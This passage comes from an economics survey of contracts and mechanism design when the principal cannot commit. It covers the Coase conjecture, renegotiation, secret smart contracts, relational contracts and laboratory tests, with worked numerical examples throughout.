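They prove that for any perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the principal offers one-period mechanisms, there is another with the same outcome in which she offers only mechanisms of this form. In this second equilibrium, the agent takes part and tells the truth, and the released belief is the one the principal gets from Bayes' rule.

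In the two-period example, the mechanism releases a belief of 1 or 1/3, with equal probability, if the buyer reports 3. If he reports 1, it always releases 1/3. A belief of 1 comes with a sale at 3. A belief of 1/3 comes with no sale, and the seller then charges 3 in the second period. The mechanism therefore splits her initial belief of 1/2 into a belief of 1, with probability 1/4, and a belief of 1/3, with probability 3/4. The average is still

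$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac12.$$

The high type gets a payoff of zero whatever he reports, so he is willing to tell the truth. The low type would risk having to pay 3 if he lied. The outcome is the same as with a posted price, except that the mechanism randomises instead of the buyer.

The message a mechanism sends to the principal never needs to contain more than a belief. It isn't needed to randomise the allocation, because the mechanism can do that directly, or to coordinate what the players do later, because they can use a public random event, such as a coin toss that both see.

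The allocation can depend on the type only through the belief because the principal sees the allocation too. If it depended on the type in any other way, she would learn more from it, and the released belief would be wrong. To tailor the terms closely to the agent, she therefore has to learn more about him. With full commitment this extra knowledge would do no harm, since she could promise not to use it.

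### From a game to a maximisation problem

With this result, the theorist can find the seller's best equilibrium by solving a single maximisation problem. The seller chooses how often to release each belief, along with the probability of a sale and the payment for each one. The buyer must be willing to take part and to report truthfully, and the released beliefs must average to the seller's initial belief. The seller's lack of commitment enters the problem through the second-period price, which must be the best one for her given the belief she then holds.

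In the example, a sale to the high type is worth 3 to the seller. A sale to the low type brings in 1 but, at even odds, raises the high type's rent by 2, so it counts as −1. At a belief of μ, selling immediately to both types contributes 3μ − (1 − μ) = 4μ − 1 to her revenue. If she waits, she charges 3 when μ is at least 1/3, which contributes 0.9 × 3μ, and 1 when μ is lower, which contributes 0.9 × (4μ − 1).

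| Belief released | Contribution if she sells now | Contribution if she waits | Second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.90 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.35 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 | 3 |

Let *w*(μ) be the larger of the two contributions at each belief and τ(μ) the probability of releasing that belief. The problem is then

$$\max_{\tau}\;\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,w(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\tfrac12 .$$

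If the seller learns nothing, her belief stays at 1/2 and she earns 1.35. If she learns everything, she earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 0.90 = 1.05. If her belief splits into 1/3 and 1, she earns ¾ × 0.90 + ¼ × 3 = 1.425. On a graph of *w*, the payoff from splitting a belief in two lies on the straight line joining the points at the two released beliefs, and no such line is higher at 1/2 than the one from 1/3 to 1. So no one-period mechanism earns the seller more in this example than posting a price of 3.

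### When posted prices are optimal

Skreta (2006) studied a buyer whose value can lie anywhere in a range and a seller who sees the buyer's message. She showed that, within this class of mechanisms, the seller can do no better than post a price in each period. Both this paper and Skreta (2015) assume a last period. This assumption determines what the principal will do in that period for any belief she might hold, so the analysis can work backward from there.

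Doval and Skreta find that a seller with two periods can do better than with posted prices if the buyer's message is hidden from her. This holds when the buyer's value may be as low as zero, the distribution of values meets a standard regularity condition and the players are patient enough. Her mechanism always sells to buyers with the highest values and sells to a middle group only with some probability. If there is no sale, she cannot tell whether the buyer had a middle value and was unlucky or had a lower value.

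Even a simplified version without the keenest group shows the advantage. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.99. With posted prices, the seller opens at about 0.495, which only buyers with values above 0.98 accept. She sells little in the first period because any sale to keen buyers then would lower her second price. She earns 0.2476.

Suppose the seller holds a secret draw in the first period. A buyer who enters has a 19 per cent chance of getting the good, and pays 0.474 only if he gets it. Everyone with a value above 0.474 enters. Because most of them lose and remain among the possible buyers, the seller is still willing to charge ½ in the second period. She earns 0.2478, which closes about a tenth of the gap between the profit from posted prices and the full-commitment profit of 0.25.

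The draw would fail if the seller could see who had entered, because she would charge only about 0.24 to a buyer who had stayed out, and keen buyers would then stay out too. When the seller sees the message, a buyer who mixes between two messages must be indifferent between their consequences. In the secret draw, an entrant strictly prefers winning to losing and only has to prefer the draw as a whole to staying out.

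With more than two periods, it is harder to say whether richer mechanisms help. They give the seller more ways to carry out a plan, but also more ways to abandon it later, and the buyer takes both into account.

### Long-term contracts that both sides can change

One-period mechanisms leave the principal free to use what she learns. A long-term contract can limit this freedom even if the parties can renegotiate it, as Hart and Tirole found in their rental model.

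In the rental example with three periods and δ = 0.9, the seller earns 3.16 with spot contracts. She cannot fully separate the types in the first period, because the low type would accept the first-period offer meant for the high type and then stop renting.

Now let her offer a contract for all three periods at a rent of 1.74 per period. She can change the terms only with the buyer's consent. A high type who accepts gains 1.26 in each period, or 3.42 in total. If he refuses, she will conclude that his value is low and charge 1 in the remaining two periods, which is also worth 3.42 to him. He is therefore willing to accept. The low type refuses, because a rent of 1.74 is more than the machine is worth to him in any period. The seller earns

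$$\tfrac12\times 4.71+\tfrac12\times 1.71=3.21.$$

The contract works because the high type's reward for revealing himself is a lower rent later instead of a large payment at the start. The low type therefore cannot collect the reward and then leave.

The seller can commit not to raise the rent of a buyer who has signed. She cannot commit never to rent to the low type, although doing so would raise her profit to 4.07, because once the buyer has refused the first offer, both gain from a new contract at a rent of 1. Hart and Tirole show that her profit is therefore the same as from a sale, which gives the buyer the same protection because she cannot charge him again for something he owns.

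| Periods | Full commitment | Sale, or rental with a renegotiable contract | Rental with spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 9.77 | 7.01 | 6.73 |

With two periods, the last two columns are equal because spot contracts can still separate the types. With more periods, the renegotiable contract avoids the ratchet effect, but it recovers only a small part of what the seller loses without full commitment. Most of her loss comes from the temptation to lower the price for the low type, and she still faces that temptation under the renegotiable contract.

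The buyer's value never changes in this model. In *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, Battaglini studies a customer whose tastes change over time, with next period's tastes depending on current ones. The best long-term contract can then be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the two parties would never both want to replace it, even if tastes rarely change.

### Negotiating over quantity as well as price

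When a seller has only one unit, a sale leaves nothing further to negotiate. If she can supply different quantities or qualities, a buyer may reveal by accepting a small order that he would like a larger one, which gives them a reason to renegotiate. Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, studies the outcome of such renegotiation.

In each round, the principal proposes a menu of contracts, and the agent picks one or keeps the contract he already has. With probability η, negotiations break off, and the parties carry out the last contract they agreed on. Otherwise, the principal proposes a new menu in the next round. If η is 1, she proposes only one menu, so she has full commitment. As η falls towards zero, she has more and more chances to revise the contract.

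For example, suppose the seller can produce any quantity *q* at a cost of *q*²/2, and the buyer values each unit at 3 or 1 with equal probability. The efficient quantity, where marginal cost equals the buyer's value per unit, is 3 for the high type and 1 for the low type. With full commitment, the seller offers only 3 units for a total price of 9. The low type doesn't buy, and the seller's expected profit is ½ × (9 − 4.5) = 2.25.

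Without commitment, if the buyer refuses this offer, both sides can still gain from trade, since the seller could sell one unit to the low type at a price of 1. As η approaches zero, the low type gets one unit for 1 and the high type gets three units for 7. The high type keeps a surplus of 2, the same as he would get from the low type's contract. The seller's profit falls to 1.5, the buyer gains 1 on average, and no surplus is lost.

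| | Seller | Buyer | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment (η = 1) | 2.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Almost free renegotiation (η near 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Strulovici proves that, for two types and under standard conditions on preferences and costs, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium approaches an outcome in which each type receives a contract that is efficient for him, as frictions become negligible. These contracts don't depend on the principal's initial belief. Even a seller who was 99 per cent sure of facing the high type would, in this limit, have to leave him a surplus of 2.

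The principal can always stop trying to extract more from the high type and immediately propose the two efficient contracts, which guarantees her nearly the limiting profit. The harder part of the proof is to show that she cannot earn more. To do so, she would have to leave the low type with an inefficient contract for a long time, but she would always be tempted to improve it.

Strulovici contrasts this with Ausubel and Deneckere's no-gap model, where players can sustain many outcomes by threatening the seller with an equilibrium in which she earns almost nothing. In Strulovici's model, the principal can secure a positive profit by proposing the efficient contracts, which rules out any equilibrium that would give her less.

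Each accepted contract binds both parties until they agree to replace it, but the principal cannot promise to stop proposing replacements. If an accepted contract were final, she could do much better. An earlier draft by Strulovici cites a 1998 model by Wang in which accepted contracts are final and the principal gets the full-commitment outcome. In the example above, she could offer the low type a tiny quantity at its full value to him. Once he had accepted it, she could sell him nothing more, so the high type would have no better offer to wait for.

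Observers might see little renegotiation in such a relationship, because the parties anticipate it and the principal proposes nearly efficient contracts from the start. Strulovici warns against concluding from this that renegotiation is difficult or unimportant.

### A contract that keeps the buyer's answer secret

In Strulovici's and in Hart and Tirole's models, the principal needs the agent's consent to leave a contract. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, remove this requirement. Their seller of a durable good can offer a contract that covers every future period, but at the start of any period she can replace it without the buyer's consent. They prove that the Coase conjecture fails, even though such a contract might seem no better than a series of one-period contracts.

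By contrast, Doval and Skreta had shown that when the buyer has two possible values and there is no last period, the conjecture holds if the seller is limited to one-period mechanisms, even rich ones. Brzustowski and colleagues report that the seller's best equilibrium is then a series of posted prices, and that her revenue falls to the low value as δ approaches 1.

The longer contract matters because it can store information that the seller doesn't have. The buyer reports his value privately when the contract starts, and the contract uses the report to set the terms of trade in later periods without revealing it to her. If she scraps the contract, she loses the use of this information and has to start again with only her own belief about his value.

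In the running example with no last period and δ = 0.99, the following contract does the job:

- In the first period, a buyer who reported 3 gets the good with probability 0.86, at a price of 1.13. A buyer who reported 1 gets nothing.
- In each later period, if the good is still unsold, it goes to the buyer with probability 0.04, whichever value he reported. He pays the value he reported.

A high type who reports truthfully can gain only in the first period, since he later pays 3. If he reports 1 instead, he will eventually pay 1, but he will probably wait a long time for the good. The probabilities make the two reports equally attractive to him, so he is willing to tell the truth.

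After the first period, the seller's belief that she faces the high type falls from 0.5 to 0.12. It stays there because both types are equally likely to get the good from then on. At this belief, a seller who starts afresh can earn no more than 1, even with full commitment. If she keeps the contract in force, she expects about 1.01, because there is some chance that the buyer reported 3 and will pay it. She therefore keeps the contract, although the good sells very slowly under it. To sell faster, she would need a new contract, and she would again have to pay the high type to reveal his value.

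This contract earns her 1.057. When δ is closer to 1, she can lower the probability of a sale in later periods to keep the expected delay, measured in discounted terms, the same, so her revenue stays at 1.057 for every δ above about 0.805.

| Probability of the high value | Full commitment | This kind of contract | Posted prices, as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.057 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 1 |

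The improvement is small if the buyer has the high value with probability 0.5. It is substantial if that probability is 0.9, though the seller still earns much less than with full commitment. These figures are lower bounds on what the seller earns in her best equilibrium. She might do better with a more complicated contract, and there may be other equilibria in which she earns less.

To prove the bound, Brzustowski and colleagues suppose that the seller earns less in every equilibrium than she would from this contract. They take one such equilibrium and change it so that she offers the contract and keeps it forever. If she offers anything else at the start, the players continue as in the original equilibrium, where by assumption she earns less. If she scraps the contract later, she can earn at most 1. She therefore has no reason to deviate, so the changed strategies are an equilibrium, which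 contradicts the assumption.

The seller could speed up trade without losing the stored report by keeping the contract in force and adding a side offer to sell at a price of 1 if the contract produces no sale in the current period. The later probability of a sale, 0.04, is just high enough that she gains nothing from this offer.

The seller binds herself only to carry out the trade that the contract prescribes in the current period and not to look at the buyer's report; she is not bound to keep the contract in force. The secrecy is essential because, if she could read the report after the first period, she would immediately charge 3 to a buyer who had reported 3 and 1 to one who had reported 1. The high type would then report 1 and wait a single period.

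Brzustowski and colleagues point out that a seller who cannot commit can benefit from having fewer contracts to choose from. If every available contract set a price of 3, she would earn the full-commitment profit because she could not cut the price. They therefore require that the seller can choose from a broad class of contracts, including every contract in which the buyer reports his value once and there is no further communication with either party.

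### How close smart contracts come to the model

A smart contract is a computer program that carries out an agreement automatically. It is usually attractive because the parties cannot easily change it. Holden and Malani's *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*, for example, proposes using smart contracts to provide the strong commitment against renegotiation that courts do not. A seller who could deploy an unchangeable program that charged 3 forever would have no commitment problem.

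Brzustowski and colleagues instead assume that the seller can switch the program off. They note that she might want this power because software has bugs, attackers find new methods, and regulations change. According to a count they cite, the issuers of 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised-finance protocols had kept "admin keys" that let them intervene. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) distinguishes strong from weak smart contracts by how costly they are to revoke or modify. By this measure, the contract in the model is as weak as possible, because the seller loses only the information stored in it when she revokes it.

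Existing platforms do not automatically provide the secrecy that the model needs. Messages on Ethereum, a widely used platform for smart contracts, are typically public, so a seller could read the buyer's report. Brzustowski and colleagues suggest that the buyer encrypt the report, keep the key, and enter it each period so that the program can determine the terms. If he entered a wrong key, the program would treat this as a refusal and nothing would happen until the next period.

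## Equilibria that reward and punish past conduct

A principal may keep a promise that no court or program enforces if breaking it would leave her worse off later. Economists call an agreement sustained this way a relational contract. It requires strategies that depend on past conduct, which stationary and Markov equilibria exclude.

### A bonus that no court enforces

Suppose an agent can make an effort that costs him 2 and produces output worth 3 to the principal. She sees whether he has worked, but he could not prove it in court, so she can promise him a bonus of 2 but he cannot force her to pay it. The situation repeats every period, with no last period.

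If strategies ignore history, the employer never pays the bonus. By the time it is due, the worker has done the work, and paying would cost her 2 without changing anything he does later. He foresees this and does not work, so both get zero, although his effort would have created a surplus of 1.

Now suppose he works only as long as she has paid every bonus so far. If she pays, she keeps 3 − 2 = 1 in every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. If she withholds the bonus, she saves 2 and gets nothing afterwards. She therefore pays if

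$$2\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if }\ \delta\ge\tfrac23 .$$

The worker's threat to stop working is sequentially rational because he has no reason to work once he expects no bonus, and the employer has no reason to pay one once she expects no work.

Dividing the surplus differently does not change the threshold. Let *w* be a wage that she pays at the start of each period and *b* the bonus at the end. She pays the bonus, and he works instead of pocketing the wage, if

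$$b\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(3-w-b)\quad\text{and}\quad 2-b\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(w+b-2).$$

Adding the two conditions cancels *w* and *b* and leaves the condition above. If δ is at least 2/3, every division of the surplus can be supported by some combination of wage and bonus. For instance, to give the agent all of the surplus, the principal pays him 3 in advance and no bonus, and he works because he would otherwise lose the job.

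### Constant terms and changing strategies

Levin (2003) shows in *Relational Incentive Contracts* that the best self-enforcing agreement can often have the same terms in every period. According to *Relational Contracting, Negotiation*, this holds when the environment does not change, no court enforces any part of the agreement, and the parties can transfer money that enters their payoffs linearly. Instead of rewarding good work today with better terms next year, a principal can add the value of those terms to today's bonus. Next year's terms can then stay the same, and the parties still have just as much to lose from a breach.

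Only the terms are stationary. The agent works after a paid bonus and stops after a missed one, so his strategy depends on history.

The value of the future relationship also limits how far pay can vary with performance. Levin finds that when the principal cannot see effort, the best agreement uses just two levels of pay, a high one for good results and a low one for the rest, because the gap between the highest and lowest pay is limited and she does best to use all of it. When the agent has private information about his costs, the best agreement may have him supply the same inefficient effort whatever his costs are.

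Constant terms may no longer be best if the agent's pay cannot fall below some minimum. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers an employer who is bound to pay the current wage and an employee who can take it and shirk. Suppose *h* hours of work produce output worth *h* and cost the employee *h*²/2, his wage must cover that cost in every period, a dismissed employee gets nothing, and δ is 0.4. The employer then does best with the following terms:

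| Period | Hours | Wage | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Third and later | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The employee earns nothing above his costs in the first two periods and works for the reward he will receive in the third. The employer delays the reward because a high wage in the third period discourages shirking in every earlier period, whereas a high wage in the first only increases what the employee could gain by taking the money and leaving. Ray proves for a broad class of such relationships that, if the temptation to cheat limits what the parties can achieve, every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually gives the agent terms as good as any such agreement can offer. The employer's initial bargaining power determines how long this takes.

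### A seller who fears her own price cuts

The seller of a durable good can use the same idea to resist the temptation to cut her price. Suppose her cost is zero, buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.99. In the stationary equilibrium, she opens at about 0.09 and earns 0.045, compared with 0.25 under full commitment. Ausubel and Deneckere use this low-profit equilibrium as the punishment for giving in to the temptation.

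Suppose the seller opens at a price of 0.496 and then lowers it by only 0.1 per cent per period. Buyers with values above 0.545 buy at once, because waiting for such small cuts isn't worthwhile, and the rest buy gradually. If she ever departs from this price path, buyers expect the low prices of the stationary equilibrium from then on and will pay no more than they would in that equilibrium.

Suppose that the remaining buyers have values up to *v*. Measured from the start of the game, as in the earlier durable-good calculations, the seller earns 0.076*v*² by continuing along the path. She earns at most 0.045*v*² by departing from it, which is the stationary profit for a market with fewer buyers and proportionally lower values. Both amounts are proportional to *v*², so cutting the price faster never raises her profit, however few buyers remain. Over the whole game she earns 0.248, almost as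 much as with full commitment.

As the periods get shorter, the stationary profit, which is all the seller earns when punished, approaches zero. Ausubel and Deneckere use this to support every profit between zero and the monopoly level, a type of result game theorists call a folk theorem. The argument needs the no-gap case, in which the seller always has some valuable sales left to lose. With a gap, she eventually prefers to sell to all remaining buyers at once and no longer fears punishment, and buyers who know this will not pay high prices earlier.

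Wolitzky's seller, who can take a customer's money and not deliver, faces a harsher threat. If she cuts her price, customers may expect her to stop delivering and so stop buying. With no future sales to lose, she then has no reason to deliver. The same threat puts a lower limit on prices. Suppose she sells a non-durable good to anonymous customers at price *p* and cost *c* per unit, with discount factor δ. Failing to deliver saves her *c* per unit today but loses her *p* − *c* in every later period, so customers trust her only if *p* is at least *c*/δ. She charges the ordinary monopoly price if it is above this limit, and *c*/δ otherwise.

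### One dataset at a time

Li finds a similar range of outcomes in the gap case, when the good is data. A broker sells consumer profiles to a manufacturer who privately knows his cost of production. A profile lets him charge that consumer exactly what the product is worth to her. Suppose his cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 3. A manufacturer with a cost of 1 can use only the profiles of consumers with values above 1. These profiles are in every dataset in the model and are worth 0.667 to him. Manufacturers with lower costs will pay more.

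With full commitment, the broker would offer a menu and earn 0.694 on average. A manufacturer with a cost of zero would buy all the profiles for 0.75, while one with a cost of ½ or more would buy only the profiles of consumers above 1, for 0.667. Manufacturers with costs in between would buy intermediate datasets.

If she can offer a full menu in every period, she needs no commitment. Li shows that in every equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, she offers the best menu at once and the manufacturer buys from it immediately. That menu serves every type, so no one is left whom she would be tempted to win over later. This differs from the case of the buyer whose value was 3 or 1, where the seller's best plan was never to serve the low type.

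Now suppose she can offer only one dataset at one price in each period. In one equilibrium, she immediately sells all the profiles for 0.667. In others, she begins with a large dataset at a price near 0.75 and then offers smaller ones for less, so that manufacturers with different costs buy at different times. If she departs from this sequence, play switches to the equilibrium in which she earns 0.667. Li proves that, if she is patient enough, she can earn any amount from 0.667 to just below 0.694. In this example, her profit is therefore only about 4 per cent higher in the best of these equilibria than in the worst, so a folk theorem need not imply large differences in profit.

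The low-profit equilibrium works as a punishment only if the seller cannot escape it. She could try to sell a large dataset at a high price by suggesting that she will offer only a poorer one later. This would be believable if quality were costly to provide, because she would want to save money on it once the keenest buyers had left. But extra profiles cost her nothing, and a manufacturer who cannot use them ignores them, so she is just as willing to keep offering the large dataset as a poorer one. A low-cost manufacturer who expects her to keep offering it will wait for its price to fall.

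Li confirms the contrast in a model with two types of buyer, where a quality of *x* costs the seller *x*²/2. The equilibrium is essentially unique, and as the players become patient, each type gets his efficient quality without delay. If the types are equally likely and value each unit of quality at 3 and 1, the seller's profit approaches 1.5, the same as in Strulovici's model with almost frictionless renegotiation.

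Li regards the existence of many equilibria as a prediction. Two brokers with identical data and customers could keep charging different prices because their customers expect different things to happen after a refusal. Testing this requires records of how offers change after refusals and after departures from customary practice, which marketplaces rarely publish.

### A worker who can refuse and come back

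The ratchet effect returns when the parties keep dealing with each other. Gerardi and Maestri found that when the firm and worker are patient, the firm either pools the types or quickly loses the high-cost worker. In the earlier numerical example, where the worker's cost is low with probability ¼, the firm earns 0.234 per period, compared with 0.271 under full commitment.

*Optimal Equilibrium Contracts in the Infinite Horizon with No Commitment Across Periods* (Chakrabarti and Kim, 2023) shows, by contrast, that if the players are patient enough, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the principal uses only spot contracts and still gets the full-commitment outcome. With the numbers above, the firm offers quality 1 with a rent of 1/3 to the low-cost worker, and quality 1/3 with no rent to the high-cost worker. The worker's choice reveals his type. In every later period, the firm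 offers him the same contract, including the rent if he is the low-cost type, although it knows it could pay that type less.

Because the rent comes in instalments, the high-cost worker cannot take the money and run. He would lose 2/3 in the first period by accepting the contract meant for the low-cost worker. The firm keeps paying because of what Chakrabarti and Kim call a carrot-and-stick strategy:

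- If the firm worsens the terms, the worker produces nothing for a fixed number of periods and then returns on slightly better terms than before.
- If he ends this stoppage early, the firm pays him no rent for the same number of periods and a reduced rent afterwards.
- If he breaks the original agreement, he also loses his rent for that time and gets a reduced rent afterwards.

Cutting the low-cost worker's pay saves the firm at most 1/3, and only once, while the firm loses a profit of 0.604 in each period without output. The worker accepts the stoppage because he gets better terms after it and would be punished for giving in. Chakrabarti and Kim check these incentives only for a worker who has revealed his type truthfully. A complete proof also has to cover a worker who has lied about his type, though in this two-type example he could not gain from lying.

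The two results differ because Gerardi and Maestri assume that a worker who refuses every contract leaves for good. A worker whose type is known will then accept any wage that slightly more than covers his costs, because he gets nothing by refusing and can always quit later. The firm can therefore take nearly all the surplus in every period, so a promise to pay him more is not credible. In Chakrabarti and Kim's model, the worker can refuse today and return tomorrow, which makes a temporary stoppage possible. The firm's beliefs do not explain the difference, since in both models it follows Bayes' rule and is certain of the worker's type once he has revealed it. Nor do stationary strategies, which Gerardi and Maestri do not assume.

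Their result also requires that there be no last period. In a final period the firm would pay no rent, so it would have nothing to lose by withholding the rent one period earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. With no last period, they can apply the same strategies to Laffont and Tirole's regulator and obtain full separation, which is impossible with two periods.

A buyer who rents a machine he values at 3 or 1 can use a similar strategy. With no last period and δ at 0.9, the seller earned 10 by charging 1 forever. In another PBE, she charges 3 forever and earns the full-commitment profit of 15. The high type rents at 3, and the low type never rents. If she lowers the price, the buyer refuses to pay anything and expects her to lend him the machine for free from the next period on. If the low type refuses a price of 0.50, he gives up a gain of 0.50 today but gets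 free use worth 9. If he paid, she would charge him 1 from then on. She is willing to lend the machine for free because he would refuse any positive price, and for the same reason she gains nothing by cutting her price.

### One broken promise and many witnesses

Even if each worker who refuses leaves for good, other workers can punish the employer. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) study an employer with a very large number of workers, each of whom privately knows whether his cost is low or high. She can promise to reward low-cost workers for revealing themselves, but only the current period's contract binds her. Every worker sees whether she keeps her promises, and if she breaks one, no worker reveals himself again.

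Suppose a quantity *q* is worth 2√*q* to the employer and costs a worker either 2 or 3 per unit. The efficient quantities are ¼ for a low-cost worker and 1/9 for a high-cost worker, which create surpluses of ½ and 1/3 per period. If the employer learned nothing about workers' costs, she would offer everyone a quantity of 1/9 at 3 per unit, giving each low-cost worker a rent of 1/9 per period. A low-cost worker will therefore reveal his cost only if he expects about as much rent in total from doing so.

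The employer prefers to pay this rent as early as possible, because the less she still owes, the less she gains by breaking her promise. But if she paid more than 3 per unit, high-cost workers would pose as low-cost ones, take the money and leave. She therefore spreads the rent over a number of periods. The best contracts of this kind have the following pattern:

- Some low-cost workers reveal themselves in every period, and eventually all of them do.
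- A worker who has just revealed himself produces more than ¼ and gets 3 per unit.
- His quantity then declines to ¼, his pay falls to 2 per unit, and he earns no more rent.
- Workers who have not revealed themselves produce less than 1/9 at first, and their quantity rises towards 1/9 as the low-cost workers leave the pool.

The low-cost worker's rent thus runs out, whereas the worker in Chakrabarti and Kim's model keeps his forever. The low-cost worker accepts the decline because he has already collected what he would have earned by not revealing his cost, so the employer owes him nothing more. She keeps her promises to more recent arrivals because other workers have yet to reveal their costs.

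For example, suppose δ is 0.99, the same number of workers reveal their types in each period, and each produces ¼ while earning rent. Each must then earn rent for about 58 periods. If the employer keeps her promises for one more period, she learns the types of a new group. She can later earn an extra ½ − 1/3 = 1/6 per period from each worker in it, which is worth about 16.5 today. She must also pay one more period's rent to the 58 groups she still owes. At ¼ per worker, this comes to about 14.6 for each worker in the new group, which is less than the gain, so she does better by keeping her promises.

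Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the same comparison settles the general case when the players are very patient. Let *S*<sub>L</sub> and *S*<sub>H</sub> be the largest surplus per period that a low-cost and a high-cost worker can create, and *h* the high-cost worker's efficient quantity. Let *s*(*q*) be the surplus when a high-cost worker produces *q*, and *D*(*q*) the difference between the two types' costs of producing it. The best contracts reveal information if, for some feasible quantity *q* no smaller than the low-cost worker's efficient one,

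$$S_L-S_H>\big[S_L-s(q)\big]\,\ln\frac{1}{1-D(h)/D(q)}.$$

If the left-hand side is smaller for every such *q*, the employer learns nothing. The left-hand side is what she gains per period from knowing that a worker's cost is low. The logarithm on the right measures how long she owes him rent, and the bracket is what each of those periods costs her. In the example, 0.167 exceeds 0.588 × 0.25 = 0.147. If the low cost were 2.5 instead of 2, the left-hand side would be only 0.067 and the right-hand side at least 0.085. Promises are therefore easier to keep when workers' costs differ more, even though the low-cost workers then demand a larger rent.

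The result assumes that the share of workers with low costs is below *S*<sub>H</sub>/*S*<sub>L</sub>, which is two thirds here. Otherwise, the employer might prefer to do without the high-cost workers. The result also applies only to contracts under which low-cost workers come forward over time, and Ekmekci and colleagues leave open whether other arrangements could do better.

The number of workers matters too. If the group is fixed and finite and the players are very patient, some worker would be the last to reveal himself. The employer would then have no more information to lose, so she would stop paying rent. The last worker would foresee this and stay silent, which would make someone else the last, until nobody revealed anything. A steady inflow of new workers solves this problem. If they replace the old ones fast enough, the employer can learn even when the condition above fails, because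 she has little time to exploit a worker before he leaves.

### Would the parties carry out their threats?

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, no player can gain by abandoning a punishment alone, but the players might gain by abandoning it together. For example, after a missed bonus, the principal and the agent both get zero, although both would be better off if they started again. But if they expect to forgive each other, the principal loses nothing by withholding the bonus, so the agent will not work.

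The principal and agent can avoid this problem by changing the terms instead of stopping work. After a missed bonus, the agent could demand a payment of 3 in advance in every period. The principal would get zero, just as if he had stopped working, so she would still pay the bonus whenever δ is at least 2/3. The agent would still work after receiving the advance payment, because shirking would return him to terms that give her the whole surplus. No surplus is lost, so they have no joint reason to change the terms again.

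Chakrabarti and Kim's stoppage wastes surplus, so both sides would rather skip it and move straight to the terms that follow. But those terms are only slightly worse for the firm than the original ones, so without the stoppage the firm would have little reason not to cut wages. Giving the worker the whole surplus after a breach, as in the bonus example, would be a more robust threat.

Renegotiation can also upset an agreement that nobody has broken. Once the high-cost worker has revealed himself, the firm knows that he should produce 1/2 instead of 1/3. This change would raise the surplus by 1/36 per period, and both would benefit if the firm shared the gain with him. The firm therefore has a reason to change his contract, although Chakrabarti and Kim argue that it has none because it already gets the whole surplus. If a low-cost worker expected the change, he could earn 1/2 per period by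 posing as a high-cost worker, and would no longer reveal himself for 1/3. The full-commitment outcome therefore requires the high-cost worker to stop work if the firm offers him a better contract. The rental seller who holds out for 3 has the same difficulty, because she and a buyer who values the machine at 1 could both gain from a lower price.

Ray raises a related doubt about employers. From the third period on, the employer in the example earns nothing from her employee, so she would dismiss him and hire a newcomer at the first-period wage if she could, unless newcomers had heard how she treated him.

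Ausubel and Deneckere's punishment is easier to believe. Buyers carry it out by refusing to pay more than the prices they expect. This gets them the good sooner and at a lower price, so they would never agree to restore the high price. But the punishment relies on the strong assumption that a single unplanned price cut, however small, convinces all buyers that the price is about to collapse.

The workers in Ekmekci and colleagues' model also lose nothing by staying silent after a breach, since each low-cost worker then earns 1/9 per period, at least as much as he could have got by revealing himself. But each then produces 1/9 instead of ¼, which wastes 1/18 per period, so the employer and the workers could all gain from a new set of promises. Ekmekci and colleagues explain the silence as a loss of trust. A worker who expects the employer to exploit anyone who comes forward will stay silent,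 and if no other worker is going to come forward, she has no reason to avoid exploiting one who does. If a new manager could persuade the workers to trust the employer again, they would recover the lost surplus, but the employer would also have less to fear from breaking her word.

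## Laboratory and workplace evidence

These models predict that the agent will foresee how the principal will use his answer, and that the principal will revise her beliefs and her offer after hearing it. In a stationary equilibrium of the durable-good game, the highest price the buyer will accept also doesn't depend on what has happened before. Most experiments test foresight, a few also let the principal learn, and almost none provide evidence on stationarity.

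A prediction can also fail because participants care about fairness as well as money. Experimenters usually assume that participants want as much money as possible, but a concern for fairness changes the game they are playing and therefore its equilibria.

### Laboratory sales of a durable good

Reynolds (2000), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly*, compared laboratory sales over one period with sales over several. According to the literature review in Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, each seller had one, two or six periods to trade with either one buyer or five, whose private values were spread evenly over a range.

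In theory, a seller with more periods should open at a lower price, because buyers expect her to cut it later. For example, if values run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.9, she should open at 0.50 with one period, 0.47 with two and 0.36 with six. In the experiment, opening prices were higher with several periods than with one.

Other results were closer to the theory. Prices tended to fall over time, and buyers rejected many profitable offers, which suggests that they expected the cuts. Average prices were below the monopoly price even with a single period, when buyers had no later offer to wait for, so this is not evidence for the Coase conjecture. Reynolds considers a form of bounded rationality a promising explanation for the departures from equilibrium.

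Several other experiments in Fanning and Kloosterman's review contradict the theory. Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995) paired each seller with one buyer over a long horizon. Opening prices were above the monopoly price and were higher when the players were more patient. Cason and Reynolds (2005) used a buyer with a high or a low value, as in the running example, and varied the chance of a second round, but opening offers hardly responded. Cason and Reynolds argue that quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often, captures some of this behaviour. Güth, Kröger and Normann (2004) found more support for the theory in a two-round game with private discount factors, where more patient sellers opened at higher prices, as predicted.

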